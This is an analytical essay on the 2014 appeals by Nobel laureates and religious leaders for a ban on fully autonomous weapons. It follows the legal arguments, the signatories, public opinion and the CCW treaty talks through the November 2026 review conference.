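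Human Rights Watch (2014) focused on such unexpected events in its own statement that day, and set out the legal argument at length in *Mind the Gap* the following April. It conceded that a court could convict someone who deliberately used a robot to commit a crime. If the user had no such intention, prosecutors would have to rely on command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime that they knew or should have known about. Human Rights Watch argued that this doctrine fits robots badly because a robot has no intentions and so, strictly, commits no crime. Even if a court ignored that, the commander might not have foreseen the attack or had time to stop it, and punishing a robot is pointless.

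Victims could try to sue instead. Human Rights Watch took the United States as its example because Americans sue readily and the country leads in the technology. The US military is immune from suits over its choice of weapons, its combat operations and its acts abroad. Contractors are also immune if they build to the government's specifications and don't deliberately mislead it. A victim who overcame these immunities would still have to prove a defect in very complex software, probably with expensive experts.

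This is a strong argument that many victims would get no justice, but a weaker one that robots create the problem. During the same session, Australia asked about command responsibility when an existing guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses its target. If the commander took proper care, probably nobody has committed a crime in that case either. The gap specific to robots covers only killings that would be crimes if a soldier had carried them out, but that have no culprit because a machine replaced the soldier. Nobody knows how common these would be.

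The signatories also left out the responsibility of states. Marauhn had discussed the responsibility of states as well as individuals, and Sweden told the May meeting that states are responsible for using such weapons. A government can owe compensation even if none of its officers is guilty. In reply to proposals for no-fault compensation, Human Rights Watch said that money alone neither punishes wrongdoers nor deters them. It is right about punishment but less convincing about deterrence, since an army that had to pay for every wrongful death would have a reason to prevent such deaths, and Human Rights Watch itself acknowledges that civil liability deters to some degree.

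Legislators could therefore close part of the gap without a ban, for instance by removing the immunities. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a philosophical paper against a ban, proposes that manufacturers and users should meet legal standards that allow courts to allocate responsibility. It is unclear whether governments would impose such standards on their own armies. Lawyers were still arguing about accountability in March 2026, when the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* opened a series of articles on the subject. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* agrees with Marauhn that responsibility stays with those who direct the fighting, but raises serious doubts about whether anyone could enforce that principle.

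### The signatories

PAX kept the declaration open for signature after the launch. Before the CCW's next talks, in April 2015, the World Council of Churches asked religious leaders to sign it and to tell governments "Never". The Council described the declaration as calling for "a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban". The declaration uses that phrase to describe what the Campaign wanted, which was stronger than what the signatories themselves requested.

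PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) listed 107 individual signatories by 12 May 2015, exactly a year after the laureates' statement. The list has 108 entries for individuals because Duleep de Chickera, a former Anglican bishop in Sri Lanka, appears twice. Desmond Tutu, the first name on the list, is the only person who signed both the laureates' statement and the declaration.

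Although the declaration was interfaith, the list is overwhelmingly Christian. It includes one Buddhist monk, one rabbi and one representative of a Muslim foundation. Two Unitarian Universalists may or may not have considered themselves Christians, and nearly everyone else clearly belonged to a church. The monk lived in Geneva, the rabbi lived in The Hague, and the Muslim foundation was based in London, so even these three had ties to western Europe. The organisations were slightly more mixed, and included a Zen group from New Zealand, two multifaith networks and an Indian forum for peace and secularism.

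The Christians included Catholic patriarchs, the Lutheran archbishop of Uppsala, Quakers, Baptists and a Russian Orthodox official from the Moscow Patriarchate. Some came from countries with much experience of war, among them the head of the Chaldean church in Iraq and the archbishop of Juba in South Sudan. About half of the 107 were in Europe or the United States, including ten in Rome, mostly leaders or members of Catholic orders. About 11 each were in Africa and Asia, and another ten were in Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands.

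At least 12 of the individual signatories held or had held a post in Pax Christi, which helped to organise the declaration. The list has 30 entries for organisations, one of which covers 17 national sections of Pax Christi. If those sections are counted separately, there were 46 organisations, of which up to 19 were PAX, Pax Christi International or its sections. The World Council of Churches pointed to signatories from its own commission on international affairs, in countries from Nigeria to Russia. The list shows that the organisers had supporters in many places, but it is poor evidence of what believers in general thought, and especially of what Muslims, Jews or Buddhists thought.

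### One more day of talks

PAX timed the launch to influence the CCW's members, who had until 14 November to agree whether to continue their talks in 2015. PAX wanted a stronger mandate than the one for 2014. In October the Campaign had repeated its request for a formal group of experts, and said in its *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2014) that four days of talks in a year was inadequate.

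Wareham addressed the CCW's members on the day of the launch. She listed the Campaign's supporters: more than 20 Nobel laureates, a growing number of scientists, a Canadian robotics company that had pledged not to help develop the weapons, and the religious leaders, whose "call to action" the delegates had received that day. She then made practical requests, such as that governments come to the next meeting ready to discuss weapons they already had that detect and attack targets. In October 2015, Wareham (2015) still cited laureates, faith leaders and scientists in one sentence, and added artificial intelligence experts.

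Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch called the proposed mandate "a big disappointment" in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting* (Goose, 2014). Delegates were debating whether to meet for four days or five, when he thought they should have been choosing between two weeks and three. He said that the CCW had only made progress on an issue when its members gave it at least three or four weeks in a year. By that standard, 2015 was unlikely to bring much progress, and Goose wanted the members to agree in 2016 to negotiate.

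The Holy See did not endorse the declaration that day. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) supported renewing the mandate and asked for an official record of the discussions, but mentioned neither the declaration nor a ban. He spent more of his speech on armed drones and the bombing of towns, which were already killing people.

Most of the states that spoke wanted the informal talks to continue, according to *Discussions on deadly weapons* (2014) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the United States saw "value" in continuing. India thought the old mandate was broad enough. Russia's delegate, Vladimir Yermakov, doubted that it made sense to discuss regulating a "virtual technology" with no working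 models. But the Palestinian delegate, Adel Atieh, alleged that automatic guns on towers around Gaza had "lethal autonomous capabilities" and had killed several farmers, according to the Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014). The Israeli army did not respond to the association's questions.

On 14 November the members agreed by consensus to meet again from 13 to 17 April 2015. The chair, Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, had proposed five days of informal talks with documentation, and nobody objected at the time. The final text allowed "up to five days", which gained the campaigners at most one day, and left the question of documentation open. It repeated the previous year's wording on what the experts would discuss, and the chair would again report under his or her own responsibility.

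There is little sign that the declaration affected the meeting. Neither Reaching Critical Will nor the Arms Control Association reports that any government cited it. The German delegate told the meeting that human control over life and death was "indispensable", which sounds much like the religious leaders' language, but Germany had already used that word in May, six months before the declaration's launch.

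## Public conscience as a legal argument, and the fate of the ban to 2026

The laureates and religious leaders had appealed to governments on moral grounds, but campaigners later used their words as legal evidence. *Heed the Call* (2018), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, argued that autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause, which applies principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience to cases that treaties do not cover. It cited both 2014 texts as evidence of what the public conscience dictated.

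### From endorsement to evidence

Every weapon must comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality, but no treaty has specific rules for a machine that picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch concludes from this gap that the Martens Clause applies. A critic could reply that the general rules already cover autonomous weapons, which would leave no gap for the clause to fill.

Lawyers also disagree about the clause's force. On the narrowest reading, it is only a reminder that the absence of a treaty ban does not make a weapon lawful, and that states should check customary law. On the broadest, humanity and conscience are independent legal standards, and a weapon that conflicts with either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, that humanity and conscience should guide the interpretation of unclear rules. Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes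 half the clause redundant, but it does not commit itself to the broad one. It says that states must at least consider the two standards, which would not by itself stop a government from building the weapon.

Human Rights Watch's argument about humanity mostly develops objections that the laureates and Archbishop Tomasi had already made, about compassion, the human reluctance to kill and the dignity of the dead. Its argument about conscience is newer. Following the jurist Theodor Meron, it looks for public conscience in the opinions of the public and of governments. It gauges public opinion from polls and the statements of experts, and trusts the experts more, because poll answers depend on the wording and people may give them without much moral thought. It counts the laureates and the clergy among the experts, saying that although their fields may differ, "they share a deep knowledge of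 the topic".

This is generous to the signatories. The laureates had taken most of their legal case from Human Rights Watch, and many of them belonged to the Campaign that it coordinated, so Human Rights Watch was partly citing its own argument as evidence that other people agreed with it. It also wrote that "more than 160 faith leaders" had signed the interfaith declaration. That figure probably includes organisations, since PAX's list of May 2015 had far fewer individuals. The expert statements that Human Rights Watch describes all criticise the weapons. They leave out the more favourable view of Ronald Arkin, who had surely thought about the weapons for longer than most of the bishops had.

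Human Rights Watch had better evidence of public conscience from people with something to lose, since a firm that turns down contracts shows its conscience more clearly than a peace campaigner who signs another appeal. By June 2018, more than 3,500 artificial intelligence and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban. The next month, over 2,850 individuals and 223 companies and other organisations pledged not to take part in making or using the weapons. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that had made a similar promise in 2014, said it was putting ethics above possible revenue.

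By April 2018, 26 governments wanted a preemptive ban, up from five in May 2014, and more than 100 wanted a legally binding instrument of some kind. Human Rights Watch then added the much larger number that wanted to keep weapons under human control, arguing that requiring such control is "effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without such control". This is the weakest step in the argument, because it works only if governments mean the same thing by "control", and Human Rights Watch admitted that nobody had defined the term. Britain, for example, had promised such control while opposing a ban.

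Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban the development, production and use of killer robots, and that regulation "would not suffice". It argued that confining the weapons to certain places, for example, would neither stop them from spreading nor respect the dignity of the soldiers they killed.

It cited blinding lasers as a precedent. At a Red Cross meeting in 1991, the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck urged that decisions on restricting weapons take particular account of the clause's criteria. Four years later, the European Parliament declared that deliberate blinding was contrary to the principles of humanity and the public conscience. But the CCW's members still had to write a protocol before the lasers were clearly illegal. The precedent suggests that the clause is more useful as a reason to make new law than as a prohibition by itself.

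### Objections from Geneva

Critics had made the main objections four years earlier, at the May 2014 talks. According to Wareham, the US delegation said that the clause does not prohibit any weapon and only restates that customary principles apply where there is no specific rule. The delegation also said that "new weapons are often publicly denounced", and it rejected the idea that public opinion could decide whether a weapon was acceptable, arguing that the law would then change whenever opinion did.

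Two of the legal experts agreed. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University said the clause imposed no additional requirements, and that reading it as an order to act on public conscience "doesn't reflect the view of many states". He also thought a preemptive ban could have moral drawbacks, because the weapons might reduce the risk to civilians. Nils Melzer accepted that public conscience was a valid ethical consideration but denied that it bound anyone. He proposed that governments try to agree on ethical limits and on guidance for states' legal reviews of new weapons.

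The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, and that it was therefore part of customary law. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the clause has no legal force, but it doesn't show that public conscience alone can make a weapon illegal, which Waxman and Melzer denied.

The Americans softened their position slightly in April 2015. They still said the clause banned nothing, but called humanity and public conscience "a relevant and important paradigm" for discussing the ethics of automation in war. Russia told the same meeting that the clause was "an integral part of customary international law". A Russian diplomat, Fyodor Martens, had proposed it in 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies.

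### What the public thinks

The polls show fairly steady opposition. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% of Americans opposed the trend towards using autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, whose lives the weapons might save, the figure was 73%. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 11,500 people in 25 countries in 2017 and found 56% opposed. Its 2018 poll, in 26 countries, found 61% opposed.

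A 2015 survey by the Open Robotics Initiative also found 56% opposed, but it reached only a little over 1,000 people in 54 countries, about 20 per country, so it is a poor guide to opinion in any one of them. It is more useful for understanding people's reasons. 34% of all respondents rejected the weapons because they believed a human should always make life-or-death decisions. On those figures, about three in five opponents had an objection that better engineering would not resolve.

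Majorities of this size, though enough to win a referendum, are weak support for the claim that the conscience of humanity forbids something. They also depend on what people have in mind when they answer. Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) with two survey experiments on Americans, which varied the circumstances instead of asking about the weapons in the abstract. People became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

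Horowitz's results are awkward for Human Rights Watch, because governments would really be deciding during an arms race and with soldiers in danger. Campaigners can fairly reply that fear is a bad guide to conscience, and that the laws of war exist partly to restrain frightened people. But by making that reply, they give up treating opinion polls as evidence of what conscience requires.

### Later appeals

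Both groups continued to make appeals. Religious organisations issued another interfaith statement in 2021, and the World Council of Churches issued a joint statement in June 2026. The next month, an assembly of Nobel laureates in Rome issued a declaration mainly about artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, a combination that neither 2014 appeal focused on.

Pope Leo XIV went beyond the 2014 texts when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. Catholic World News reported the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Like the signatories of 2014, he said that decisions about life and the use of force must stay under human oversight, but he also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The religious leaders of 2014 had worried that nobody would answer for a robot's killings, but had not considered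 that the law might treat the robot as a person. The pope added that many ethical principles were already known and that the world needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The interfaith declaration had not said where governments should negotiate.

### The weapons arrive

Some of the experts the laureates mentioned had expected fully autonomous weapons in less than 20 years, and they were right. By August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross was describing the weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

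How common these weapons are is less clear. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but he was referring particularly to drones, not all of which are autonomous. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gave a more cautious account, citing activists who said that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances but not widely rolled out. This account is probably the better guide, since activists have no motive to play the problem down.

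The laureates also predicted an arms race, and the ICRC says that one is under way. Their fear that robots would make governments readier to go to war is much harder to test, because recent wars had many other causes. The prediction that robots would fail to tell civilians from fighters is also hard to test, because an army that uses such a weapon has little reason to publish its mistakes.

### From a ban to "prohibitions and regulations"

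Once armies had begun to use the weapons, a ban could no longer be preemptive. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had another reason to change its demand. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the Campaign had modelled its strategy on those against landmines and blinding lasers, which dealt with distinct objects. Autonomy is a function, which engineers can add to a drone, a tank or a ship, perhaps with a software update. A treaty therefore has to set obligations for how people use weapons, as well as prohibit certain weapons.

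Campaigners now ask for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged governments to keep every part of their draft text that helped ensure meaningful human control, and to turn those parts into binding rules. It singled out measures to help users understand how a weapon functions. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the draft's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" a "valuable framework". Eight years earlier, it had written that regulation would not suffice.

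The new demand may be less of a retreat than it looks. A treaty that prohibited every weapon without meaningful human control would forbid much the same weapons as the old ban, and the regulations would apply only to weapons that people still controlled. How closely the treaty matched the old ban would depend on how strictly it defined control.

Regulation is harder to reconcile with the objection based on dignity. If it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, it is still wrong when the machine's area and time of operation are limited. A treaty could meet the objection by forbidding machines to target people while letting them shoot down incoming missiles. Wareham records that the Czech delegation suggested something similar in May 2014, saying it could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions without human involvement but not one on air defence.

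### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members held three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the formal group of experts that the Campaign had wanted. The group began work in 2017. In 2018, Human Rights Watch hoped for a finished protocol by the end of 2019, but the members did not tell the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" until 2023, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records.

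Supporters of a treaty won large majorities at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding. Its disarmament committee passed the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly adopted another by 164 to 6 in December 2025, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows. Support had stopped growing by the autumn of 2026, when 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

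The holdouts also matter, though they are few. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, but China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those abstaining, and many of these states were investing heavily in military AI (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

The group of experts finished its work on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its members agreed by consensus on elements including a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on accountability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria, however, complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last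 minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

By then over 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the convention's 128 members.

### The word "negotiate"

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for its seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported this at first and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, and Russia and the United States then spent the week weakening the text.

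The supporters made concessions in stages. By Friday night they had accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" rather than a protocol. At about two on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone from the text. The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

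Russia had said at the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applied to the weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form. In an undated statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry also opposed "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines. If existing law were enough, Russia would lose little from a treaty that spelled it out, so its resistance suggests that it expects a treaty to forbid things it now considers lawful.

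American officials had a more practical objection. Breaking Defense (2023), citing a State Department statement, reported that the US feared a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it, and preferred non-binding guidelines. In March 2026 the US again declined to accept fixed thresholds of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The worry that some countries would cheat is reasonable, because inspectors can count missiles but would find it much harder to establish whether a person authorized a drone to fire. But guidelines are no easier to verify, and a government that would break a treaty would presumably ignore them too.

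Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though ABC News reports that she also acknowledged it could be seen as a "glass half full or half empty". Her reading has some merit, since in 2013 the members could agree only to discuss "questions" for four days, and now they had agreed to draft an instrument by a set date. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, thought that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and either country can still veto it in 2028.
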